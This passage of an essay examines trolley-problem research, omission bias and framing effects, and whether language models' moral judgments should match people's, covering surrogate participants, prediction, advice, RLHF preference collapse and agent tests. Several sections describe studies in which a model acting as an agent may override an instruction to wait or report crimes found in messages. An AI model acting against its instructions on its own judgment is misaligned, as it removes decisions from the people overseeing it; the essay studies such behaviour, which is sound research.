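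Thomson raised a problem for the explanation with the loop case, where the side track leads back to the five and the worker's body stops the trolley. The worker is now a means, but Thomson thought an extra stretch of track could hardly make it wrong to turn the trolley. The answers that Awad and colleagues collected partly support her view. Approval fell by 9 points between the switch and the loop, and by another 21 points between the loop and the footbridge. Using someone as a means seems to matter to people, but most of the gap between the switch and the footbridge must come from other differences, such as personal force.

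Thomson preferred to explain the footbridge by the man's rights, but in 2008 she changed her mind about the switch. Her new argument added a third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself. Few of us would choose that, and Thomson argued that someone who is unwilling to sacrifice himself may not sacrifice a stranger instead, just as you may not steal a wallet to give to charity. She held that turning the trolley onto the stranger is wrong even without the third option. On this view, people are mistaken to approve of the switch. The encyclopedia also reports a reply by Fitzpatrick, who argues that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice and that the reasons for limiting the number of deaths remain strong.

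The legal scholar John Mikhail compares moral judgment to language. Speakers can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. Linguists call this knowledge competence and distinguish it from performance, which includes slips caused by tiredness or a poor memory. In *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, Mikhail (2005) objects that Sunstein offers a theory of performance errors without a theory of the underlying competence, which we need in order to tell which judgments are errors.

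Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously break down an agent's action into a chain of means, ends and side effects. On the footbridge, the agent first commits several violations against the man, and these are the means of saving the five. At the switch, the violations are side effects that come after the trolley has turned. Mikhail suggests testing this by asking people which descriptions sound right. They should accept "He turned the train by throwing the switch" and reject "He threw the switch by turning the train". They should also reject "He threw the switch in order to kill the man", because the death was not one of his aims. If people agree on such descriptions, they share an analysis of the action that is much more than disgust at pushing.

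Mikhail also points to the law of armed conflict, which prohibits attacks aimed at civilians but allows some harm to civilians as a side effect of a justified attack. People therefore distinguish between means and side effects in considered rules as well as in quick reactions, though this doesn't show that the rules are right.

The trap door result is a problem for Mikhail, because the man is used as a means whether he is pushed or dropped, yet approval differed by 28 points. Mikhail could reply that pushing adds another violation, the unwanted touch. But an unwanted touch is a small wrong compared with a death, and it is hard to see why it should decide whether saving five lives is permissible.

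### Declining to act in both versions

In the deer case, someone who declines to act both times leaves the deer to suffer when the friend is waiting for their go-ahead, but lets it die when the friend is about to kill it. The results differ even though the person follows the same rule in both cases. Baron and Goodwin point out that anyone who consistently applies the rule "first, do no harm" to dilemmas in which both options cause harm will appear biased against action.

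Whether the two answers are principled depends on the reasons behind them. "I won't have an animal killed on my word" supports both answers if the speaker also thinks it permissible to let the friend decide. "The deer should have a chance to live" is a reason to decline when the friend is waiting, but also a reason to stop a friend who is about to kill it. "The deer shouldn't suffer" is a reason to tell the waiting friend to go ahead. A person who appeals to the deer's life in one version and its suffering in the other has changed their view of what is good for the deer, even though its condition is the same in both.

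Kamm thinks a bystander must not turn a trolley away from five people and towards five others, and that this still holds if the two groups are swapped. Different people die in the two versions, but the bystander's reason for not turning the trolley is the same. Derek Parfit had argued that a threat's direction gives no reason against redirecting it. Kamm replies that if this were the whole truth, we should be indifferent between turning the trolley and leaving it alone when there are five people on each side.

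Most defenders of the doing–allowing distinction allow good results to outweigh it when enough is at stake. We can express such a view as a weight *w* on harm that the agent causes. The agent should act if

*w* × harm caused < harm prevented.

In an infection case from the researchers who ran the tennis study, treatment carried a 15% risk of brain damage and doing nothing a 20% risk. Someone who gives harm from treatment a weight of 2 declines it, because 2 × 15 is more than 20. When the risks are swapped, the same person declines again, because 2 × 20 is more than 15. Anyone with a weight above 20/15, or about 1.33, declines both times.

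The weight also gives a testable prediction. If treatment still carries a 15% risk, a person with a weight of 2 should accept it once the risk of doing nothing rises above 30%. Someone who declines at 35% must have a higher weight or an absolute rule. If the implied weight is 1.5 in one case and 10 in a similar one, and the person can't name a relevant difference, they aren't applying a principle with a fixed weight. A single pair of answers can't show this, so an experiment that only swaps two outcomes can't distinguish principled refusals from unprincipled ones.

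Passing the test isn't enough to justify a refusal. In the infection case, as in vaccination, the same person faces the risks of treating and of not treating, so a doctor who gives double weight to the risks of treatment may be consistent and still serve the patient badly.

### What happens when people think about their reasons

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, found no sign in three experiments that thinking about reasons weakens people's refusals to harm one person for the sake of several. It should weaken them if they are gut reactions that reasoning corrects. The researchers asked some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers and others to go with their first reaction. Everyone then judged 48 dilemmas (12 stories in four versions each).

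The versions separately vary whether a moral norm forbids the action or calls for it, and whether the action leads to better or worse results overall. In one story from this line of research, a surgeon could kill a patient to provide organs for others. In a reversed version, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so.

The researchers analysed the answers with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. The model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability *C*. If not, the person follows the norm with probability *N*. If neither decides the answer, the person chooses inaction with probability *I*. When a norm forbids an action that would have better results, the probability of accepting the action is therefore

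*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

In the third experiment, the estimates for people who followed their first reaction were 0.27, 0.61 and 0.55. The predicted acceptance rate for such actions is therefore 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.39 × 0.45, or about 40%. These people accepted 39%.

| Experiment (total participants) | *N*: first reaction / reasons | *C*: first reaction / reasons | *I*: first reaction / reasons |
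|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (165) | 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.44 |
| 2 (249) | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.59 |
| 3 (503) | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, with Cohen's *d* between 0.36 and 0.54. It had no reproducible effect on sensitivity to consequences or on the preference for inaction. In the third experiment, another group thought about their intuitions instead of their reasons. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, about the same as for people who followed their first reaction. The groups took similar amounts of time, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought.

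These results count against the premise in Greene's second argument that ties respect for moral norms to automatic emotion. *Beyond Trolleyology* proposes instead that people can become sensitive to a norm by thinking about whether an action meets a standard, even without an emotional reaction. The results also suggest that the preference for inaction is separate from respect for norms, since only respect for norms reliably grew.

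However, reflection doesn't always lead people closer to the truth. Participants in the reasons group knew they would have to explain some of their answers, and "killing is wrong" may be easier to defend to a stranger than a calculation. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) also notes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about.

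Baron and Goodwin's deeper objection is that the model's estimates depend partly on answers that go against both the norm and the consequences. They suspect that most people who give such answers have understood the story differently from the researchers. In one dilemma, paying a ransom would save a journalist from beheading but help guerrillas buy weapons to kill many more people. The researchers apparently assume that a norm calls for paying, but a participant may disagree. Thinking about reasons might change how people interpret the stories, and the model would record this as greater respect for norms.

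The third experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. About three-fifths of the change in people's responses to norms came from dilemmas in which norms and consequences conflict, and the rest from those in which they agree. But Baron and Goodwin consider some of the conflicting dilemmas ambiguous too. They suggest using norms that apply equally to acts and omissions. In their example, a health service can give everyone a test that saves 1,000 lives or give a random half of its members a better test that saves 1,100. The norm of equal treatment favours the first option whichever test the service was already planning to use, so a researcher can swap the default without changing the norm. When Baron and Goodwin ran such an experiment, answers that went against both the norm and the consequences largely disappeared.

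### The same facts in different words

Framing effects are much harder to defend, because the facts are the same in both descriptions. If people understand this about the disease problem but would still choose differently depending on the wording, at least one of their choices must rest on something other than the facts. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree on this.

Philosophers can still disagree about how much framing effects matter. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that they make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. In 2016, Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied that this depends on how likely the framing is to change a person's verdict. A statistically significant difference between two groups doesn't show that this is likely, because it can arise when only a few people change their verdict. She re-examined the published experiments to see how often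 framing changed verdicts, and concluded that the intuitions were much more reliable than Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested.

The difference in percentages between two wordings puts a lower limit on how many people the wording affects. In the disease problem, the difference was 50 percentage points, so at least 50 in every 100 people would have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. If a change of wording lowered approval of an act from 60% to 50%, it might have affected only 10 in every 100. The true number could be higher, because people who change in opposite directions cancel each other out. To find it, researchers would have to give the same people both wordings, preferably far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer.

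Researchers also tend to choose cases where they expect an effect, so their results may overstate how easily wording changes ordinary moral judgments. Bartels (2008) found that moral judgment is highly sensitive to context and warned that studying only trolley problems might limit how far the findings generalise. Whether people's verdicts are stable in one kind of case, such as trolley problems, doesn't show whether they are reliable in others, such as murder or vaccination.

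Some apparent errors may be reasonable responses to what a speaker's choice of words implies. A doctor who says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation may seem to be recommending it, while one who says that 10 of 100 die may seem to be warning against it. Readers of the disease problem might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The certain option would then be better in the first wording than in the second. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when researchers state that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die. Any difference in choices that remains between the two wordings is hard to defend as reasonable.

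The order of two cases can also change people's judgments. Someone who has just rejected pushing the man off the footbridge may judge flipping the switch more harshly than someone who reads the switch case first. This can be reasonable for a newcomer, because the first case may bring to mind a consideration that also applies to the second, but that reason doesn't apply to a philosopher who has known both cases for years.

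In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from such effects. They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases about acts and omissions, the doctrine of double effect and moral luck. The order of the cases affected all three groups' verdicts by a similar amount. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which suggests that some of them fitted their principles to the verdicts they had just given.

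In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested a trolley case and a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were again as susceptible to the effects as other academics. This was true even of philosophers who reported expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects.

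Byrd's *Intuitive and Reflective Reasoning in Philosophy* describes the wider worry that systematic errors among philosophers would threaten the integrity of their field. In the trolley dispute, philosophers who defend the means principle can't assume that their training has made their intuitions about it stable. But the order in which cases are presented can make people either more or less favourable to a sacrifice, so order effects don't support the view that sacrificing one for five is correct.

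### What people are competent at

Moral competence is the ability to reach morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Good moral performance is giving such answers, whatever the reason. The two sides disagree about whether people's ordinary judgments show competence or only good performance.

If Sunstein is right, much everyday moral judgment relies on simple cues that usually give the right answer. People condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because acting usually accompanies malice and certain harm, and they can go wrong when a case separates acting from these features. Baron is more critical, because people also prefer inaction when choosing for themselves, so the preference may never have been about morality. Greene trusts emotion for familiar problems and reasoning for new ones. On his view, a person who refuses to push the man has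 a generally useful aversion to violence but has applied it to one of the rare cases where violence would save lives.

Foot, Woollard and Kamm hold that people who distinguish doing from allowing, or means from side effects, are responding to real moral reasons, even if they can't state them. These philosophers can still count some of those people's judgments as mistakes. For example, they can say that people judge the footbridge case competently but misapply the same distinction when they refuse a vaccine that makes their own child safer.

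Mikhail also credits people with competence, but he means that they follow tacit rules, which explain their judgments without making them correct. In grammar there may be no further question of correctness, since a language has no correct rules apart from those its speakers follow. But most of us think that a society whose members all tacitly accepted slavery would be wrong about it, however reliably they applied their rules.

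Mikhail's distinction between competence and performance also requires independent evidence that a judgment is a slip. Otherwise, a theorist could dismiss any inconvenient judgment that way. In language, slips tend to disappear when a speaker has more time, pays closer attention or sees the sentence written down. Framing effects look like slips because people can see that the two descriptions are equivalent once someone points it out. But neither a delay nor familiarity with the problem reduced these effects in the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. Either these are unusually persistent slips, or people's rules are less definite than Mikhail supposes and leave some cases unsettled, so wording or order can affect the judgment.

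## When is matching people the right standard for a model?

Whether a model should match people depends on what the model is used for. A model's moral judgments have four main uses. Researchers have models stand in for participants in experiments, or ask them to predict what people will judge. Users ask models for advice, and organisations let models act on their behalf, for example by sending a report or shutting a valve.

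Suppose 70% of people wrongly think it is permissible to stay silent about a certain danger. A model's ideal response then depends on what the model is used for.

| Use | Ideal response |
|---|---|
| Standing in for participants | "Permissible" in 70% of repeated answers |
| Predicting | "About 70% of people will call it permissible" |
| Advising | "It is wrong to stay silent", with reasons |
| Acting | The model warns someone, if it has the authority to |

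Only a stand-in has to reproduce the mistake. A predictor has to know about it, while an adviser or agent should avoid it.

### Standing in for research participants

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios with ratings from GPT-3.5. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from stealing a parking space to saving someone from being hit by a car. The correlation was 0.95 overall and stayed above 0.93 within separate groups of men, women and people of different ages.

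The proposal is to use models to develop hypotheses, try out questions and provide an extra check on human results, which is more modest than the title suggests. The paper also warns that a model can act as only one participant, because it tends to reduce many people's views to the most common one.

The model's judgments differed from people's mainly where intuitions compete. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. This matters for research on omission bias and trolley cases, because researchers design those vignettes so that moral considerations conflict.

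Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) reply in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that none of the three recommended uses replaces human participants. Developing hypotheses never required participants. Trying out questions is partly a way to find wording that people misunderstand, and a model that reads very well won't misunderstand the same wording. Using a model to check human results still requires collecting those results from people.

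When a model gives a surprising answer to a new vignette, people might agree with it, or the model might have reacted to something in the prompt that people would ignore. Researchers can find out which only by asking people.

A model with a long record of accurate answers to new vignettes would weaken this objection, because even its surprising answers would be some evidence. Harding and colleagues reply that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. A model trained on older text would miss such a change. Researchers must therefore keep checking models against people, but it doesn't follow that every study needs a full set of participants.

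*Validating language models as study participants* (2025) contrasts two ways to use simulated answers. One is to adjust the model until its answers seem interchangeable with people's, which may be good enough for exploring ideas. The other is to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. For omission bias, the correction could work like this:

estimated human gap = model's average gap on all vignettes + average of (human gap − model gap) on the vignettes that people also judged.

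A model used as a stand-in for people doesn't have to match them exactly if researchers measure the mismatch and it is fairly regular. Suppose a model rates 2,000 pairs of vignettes and judges harmful action 30 points worse than harmful inaction on average. People then rate a random 100 of the pairs. On these, the average gap is 12 points for people and 28 for the model. The model's gap is 16 points too large, so subtracting 16 from its overall average of 30 gives an estimated human gap of 14. If the difference between people and the model is similar from pair to pair, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 100 human-rated pairs alone.

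Even a model that matches people's answers perfectly may not give them for the same reasons. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as one of the fallacies. For example, if people prefer inaction because they fear blame, a model could give the same answers without any fear. Removing the threat of blame from a vignette might then change people's answers but not the model's.

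Models are also limited in which populations they can represent. According to the 2023 proposal, they can't represent people whose cultures are missing from their training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania, and even within the United States most models fail to capture the views of people over 65 and of the highly religious. These gaps are reasons to doubt the hope, described in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, that simulated participants will let researchers study a wider range of people.

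### Predicting what people will judge

When a model is asked to predict people's moral judgments, researchers should score its predictions against human data and ignore the judgment it gives when asked for its own. The two can differ, just as a political forecaster can predict that voters will support a policy she thinks is unjust.

An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes a test of such predictions. Researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary respondents, along with messages and questions from real American survey experiments, and had it estimate how those people would respond. Its estimates correlated strongly with the real results. The article cautions that a useful forecast isn't the same as understanding. Campaign staff choosing between messages may need only the forecast, but a psychologist usually wants to know why a message works.

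A prediction also has to specify whether it is about people's judgments or their behavior, because people often approve of one thing and do another. A model could correctly predict what most people judge and still be wrong about what they do.

### Three questions to the same model

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates what is right, what people do and what the model would do. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime and knows the offender to some degree. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime over four levels. For assault, these ran from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones. They also varied the offender's relationship to the witness, from stranger to family member. They then asked one of three questions:

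- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

Combining these with several crimes and wordings gave 1,296 prompts, and each of six models answered every prompt three times. On average, the models chose reporting more than 90% of the time when asked what was right, and at a similar rate when asked what they would do themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and these predictions depended much more than their other answers on how close the witness was to the offender.

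In one case, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report him, citing justice and the danger to others. When asked whether people report a friend in that situation, it answered "no" and cited loyalty.

The two answers are compatible, although the paper calls the gap between them an inconsistency. Many people fail to do what they should, so a model may be right both about what people should do and about what they would do. The gap would be a fault only if one of the answers were wrong. For example, loyalty might be a good reason not to report a brother for shoving someone. A model that ignored that reason would be giving poor moral advice, regardless of what most people do.

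The study doesn't establish that the predictions were accurate. The models ranked 80 of the scenarios much as four annotators did, with an average error of about 23 percentage points. But according to the paper, the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, so their answers can't show how often people do report. The scenarios also mostly have an expected answer, since few people defend covering up a serious crime, and the three answers may relate differently in a trolley case.

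The design is still useful because it lets researchers score one model on both standards. For the flu vaccine in Ritov and Baron's study, they could ask what risk the average reluctant parent would accept and then what risk a parent should accept. If a model answered "about 5 deaths in 10,000" to the first question and "anything below 10" to the second, its first answer would score very well on human-likeness. Its second would be correct on the view that only the child's chance of survival matters. If researchers asked only for the model's own verdict, they would find that it differs from people's but not that the model can predict what people think.

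### Human judgment as evidence

Most researchers compare models' moral judgments with a standard such as crowd ratings or expert opinion. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 did this. Only 28 checked whether the judgments were consistent, and only 10 checked whether they were reasonable.

For advice, a defender of the human standard can argue as follows:

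1. Nobody can measure moral truth directly, as one can measure temperature.
2. People test moral theories partly against their judgments about particular cases.
3. Therefore a judgment that most people share is some of the best evidence available about what is right.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how strong agreement among people can be as evidence. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes–no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Agreement is also much weaker evidence when the same influence affects everyone, because their answers are not independent.

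Psychologists chose many of the best-known vignettes to reveal a shared influence on people's judgments, so these are the cases where such an influence is most likely. Human agreement is therefore good evidence that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but weaker evidence that silence about the cayenne pepper is less bad than recommending it. A defender of matching people can reply that the standard should be their considered judgments, made after seeing both versions of a case and hearing the arguments. This is a better standard for an adviser, but most comparisons between models and people use quick answers from participants who had done neither.

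Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single correct answer to score against. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts are consistent and fall within reasonable bounds. Someone still has to set those bounds, but this is easier than choosing one right answer. For example, two people who disagree about whether to turn the trolley can still agree that turning it for fun would be unreasonable.

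Almeida and colleagues raise a different worry. If models could give systematically more moral answers than people do, the danger might be in aligning them with our lower standards. One of their experiments suggests how this could happen. It concerned consent to medical treatment, sex or a police search by people who think the decision through, people who could but don't, and people who can't.

In the original study, people agreed slightly more that consent was valid when a capable person had not thought the decision through (6.38) than when the person had (5.98). The three models analyzed, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, showed the reverse. Philosophers and lawyers usually hold that consent is valid only if it is autonomous, and on one reading this requires the person to actually think the decision through. By that standard, the models made the better distinction, but they would score lower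 on a test of human-likeness because of it.

The same experiment shows that a model's judgments aren't better just because they differ from people's. Llama 2's ratings averaged 2.22, compared with 5.70 for people. Because it rated even careful, capable adults as mostly unable to consent, it would be useless for advising a doctor.

We don't need a complete moral theory to recognise that a model's standards are better than people's. People who see both endings of a story mostly accept that the conduct was equally negligent in each, so a model that rates the negligence equally from the start does better by their own standards. Attitudes also change, which is another reason not to tie a model's advice to a survey. A model that matched American opinion just before the shift that Harding and colleagues describe would have given advice that many Americans soon rejected.

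Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges the best systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". If so, a model that matched the median human would give worse moral advice than it could. But the essay recommends that readers convince themselves by asking a capable model about moral problems, and a fluent answer can impress a reader without being right.

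### Is removing a bias an improvement?

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi question whether a less biased model gives better advice. They argue that some biases help people decide well, and that removing a bias is not neutral because someone must decide what the model should do instead.

Their example is a self-driving car heading for three pedestrians, which could turn and hit one instead. A car with a preference for inaction would carry straight on, but neither going straight nor turning is morally neutral. Developers who remove the preference therefore replace one moral assumption with another, which people who trust machines too readily may mistake for impartial calculation.

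If correcting a bias involves a moral choice, so does leaving it in place. The lack of neutrality therefore gives developers no reason to prefer the biased model. A stronger objection to keeping the bias concerns effects that depend only on wording. If two users describe the same problem differently and receive opposite advice, at least one has received the worse advice, unless the two options are equally good.

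Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi can reply that consistency makes the choice of answer more important. Suppose a model's advice depends on which of two equally common wordings a user chooses, so that half the users receive the better advice. Once the model gives everyone the same answer, either all of them receive the better advice or none do. If the developers choose the better answer with probability *q*, the expected share of well-advised users changes from 1/2 to *q*, so removing the bias helps on average only if *q* is above 1/2. Developers who think carefully should usually do better than chance, but a careless correction could give every user the worse advice.

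The proposed alternative is to keep a bias where it works well. Someone must then decide what counts as working well, and the three researchers acknowledge that this varies with the context and with people's interests. Their example is a doctor who describes a treatment positively to give a patient hope. That may justify the doctor's wording, but it doesn't follow that an adviser should change its view of the treatment because of that wording. Yes–no bias is even harder to defend as useful, since people hardly have it.

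### Imitators and reasoners

A model that gives good advice on a test may not do so in new cases. Julia Haas and colleagues raise this concern in a February 2026 *Nature* paper that proposes a roadmap for testing moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they think current tests fail to distinguish competence from good performance, which requires only appropriate answers. A model that has read the standard dilemmas and their commentaries can perform well by imitation, and its answers might be exactly the same as those of a model that works them out from what matters morally.

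Haas and colleagues argue that the difference between competence and imitation matters even when a model's answers are good, because competence is probably the best evidence that good performance will continue at scale. If a hospital let a model allocate organs, some patients would have circumstances that appeared in no test, and a model that only imitated good judgment could fail in those cases without warning.

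They recommend testing models with unfamiliar questions for which memorised answers would be misleading. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They suggest an international effort to develop separate evaluations for moral differences between cultures.

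People's approval can't replace such tests. Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. Readers may prefer an answer because it is clear and polite, but an imitator can also write clearly and politely.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that recent tests underrate models. They re-examine MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should include. Strong models' analyses had covered only about 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

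They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After they had models rewrite these points, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. RIET Lab tested 12 models on applying a moral principle and likewise attributes much of their low scores to the output format and the framing of the task.

These results show that a low score on such a test is poor evidence of incompetence. They give less support to the claim that the models are competent, because a list can include a point without giving it the right weight, and a long list is more likely to include any given point. The small model Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points this way, close to the 84–89% covered by far more capable models. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the revised test hardly distinguishes between them.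 Yet irrelevant passages strongly affected a Gemma model of the same size in Shaw and colleagues' study, so a model can evidently list the right considerations and still be swayed by irrelevant ones.

Zhu and Lazar accept that models may fail in messier settings and that their results don't show whether models judge for the right reasons. They also point out that nobody tested people on the original task. Without that comparison, a model's score of 60% could be better or worse than a person's.

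Comparing models with people is difficult because human moral judgment often depends on intentions, and it is unclear whether an artificial system has anything equivalent. Researchers face a similar difficulty with infants and animals, which can't explain why they act, so they design tests of behaviour. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), by Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, applies this approach to artificial agents. Someone who volunteers for a charity may want to help or may want to look good. If volunteering becomes more demanding, a person who wants to help should be slower to stop than one who wants to look good.

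The researchers tested this idea on agents that learned from rewards by trial and error. As helping required a greater sacrifice, agents whose rewards included the welfare of others kept helping more than agents with selfish rewards did. The test thus distinguished motives that the researchers had built in. It would be less conclusive for a chatbot, because one with a rigid habit of helping would also keep helping as the sacrifice grew. A morally sensible agent should also stop helping at some point, because nobody has to ruin themselves to do a stranger a small favour.

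### Changing one feature at a time

In the tests Haas and colleagues propose, a competent respondent's judgment should change when a morally relevant feature changes and stay the same when only an irrelevant one does. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, and it doesn't matter whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

Changing a detail in a vignette and checking whether a model's rating moves the right way can reveal errors without new human ratings. Suppose people rate an ordinary lie at −2 and a lie that keeps a party a surprise at 2, and two models match people by rating the ordinary lie at −2. When the researcher adds the party, one model moves to 2 and the other stays at −2, because it was reacting to the word "lie". Comparing the models with people on the party version would also expose the second model, but only if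 someone had collected human ratings of that version. Most of us can tell which way the rating should move without a survey.

A match can also hide a fault that people share. If the order of two cases affects people and a model equally, the model is perfectly human-like, and only a test that reverses the order will show the problem. Conversely, a model may respond to all the right features yet disagree with people about how bad each lie is.

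Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built such a test for models that act. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site with a developing chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but waiting may allow a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the scenario, varied the expected harm over five levels, up to poisoning a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Either choice was acceptable, but the model should intervene equally often across paraphrases, and its intervention rate should not rise and then fall as the expected harm increases.

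Some differences between paraphrases will arise by chance, so the researchers subtract the variation that random sampling would produce:

variation due to wording = *s*² − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

Here *s*² is the variance of the five intervention rates, *p* is their average, and *n* is the number of runs per paraphrase. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the rates are 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%. Their variance is 0.001, which is less than the 0.0025 expected from chance, so they show no sign that wording matters. If the rates are instead 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%, the variance is 0.205 and nearly all of it comes from wording, although the average is still 50%.

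In tests of nine leading models on three scenarios, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model made a given choice by up to 99 percentage points at a single level of harm. No model behaved coherently in all three scenarios, and success in one didn't predict success in another.

An agent that always waited, however many children the spill would poison, would pass both tests. Libert and colleagues also included versions in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favours the same choice, for example because a manager has given permission to intervene. An agent that still waited in those versions would fail.

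The method also requires some moral judgment, because someone must decide which features are relevant. It's easy to decide that the day of the week is irrelevant, but hard to decide whether it matters if a man is pushed or dropped through a trap door. In disputed cases, the test can show which features a model responds to, but not whether it should respond to them.

### When the model acts

Snoswell and colleagues treat advisers and agents as separate uses, partly because a user can reject bad advice, whereas an agent's decision may take effect before anyone sees it. They also report that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour conforms to them. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you report it?" might therefore not report it when it has access to an email account.

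An agent also has to notice the moral problem. A vignette presents the relevant facts in a few sentences, but an agent may find them scattered among hundreds of routine messages. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, only one made models pick out the morally relevant details from raw information. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert people on ready-made vignettes, but that several did significantly worse when they had to find the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

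Even when people are right about what a person should do, a model in the same role may have good reason to act differently. Someone who sees a burglary should probably report it. But suppose an agent reads a million messages, of which 100 reveal a crime, and mistakes 1% of the innocent ones for evidence of a crime. Even if it catches all 100 crimes, it will also make about 10,000 false accusations, so only about 1% of its reports will be correct. Matching the witness's readiness to report would do a great deal of harm. The agent should require stronger evidence than the witness has, or pass its suspicions to a person who can check them.

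An organisation choosing between a model and an employee still needs to know how often each would make a serious mistake in the same job, and whether the two together would do better. Libert and colleagues did not give their scenarios to people, so their results show that the models were unreliable but not that an employee would have handled the leak more consistently.

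## Is amplifying a human effect worse than matching it?

A model that amplifies a human effect is less human-like than one that matches it, but it may be closer to or further from the right answer. That depends partly on why its effect is larger. The model may always give the majority's answer, respond more strongly than people do to the detail that changed, or have a mild leaning that the answer format turns into a firm verdict. The size of the effect alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

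### Always giving the majority's answer

Suppose a model has learned exactly how people divide over Knobe's two chairman stories, where 82% called the harm intentional and 23% called the help intentional. If the model always gives the more common answer, it will call the harm intentional every time and the help intentional never, so the gap grows from 59 percentage points to 100. The model has no tendency that people lack and doesn't react to harm more strongly than they do. Its answers would look just like those that Almeida and colleagues got from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro.

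The gap grows only because 82% and 23% are on opposite sides of 50%. If the human figures were 82% and 55%, the same model would say "yes" to both stories and the gap would vanish.

Post-training can push a model towards majority answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse the usual method of training a model on people's ratings. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is then

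exp(*r*₁) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)].

Developers next train the language model to write replies with high scores. If 51% of raters prefer reply 1, it scores only slightly higher than reply 2, but a model that simply maximises the score will give reply 1 every time. A 51–49 split becomes 100–0, although the reward model recorded the split correctly. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

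In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If *β* is the strength of the penalty and there are only two possible replies, the best compromise is

odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^(1/*β*).

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and raters split between the two as Knobe's participants did. If *β* is 1, the model reproduces the human "yes" rates of 82% and 23%. If *β* is 0.5, the rates become 95% and 8%, and if *β* is 0.1, they become practically 100% and 0%. This is only an illustration, because real raters compare whole replies and may prefer one for its tone. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model that scores best in training reproduces the raters' split. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch with the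 reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

### Stronger reactions and forced choices

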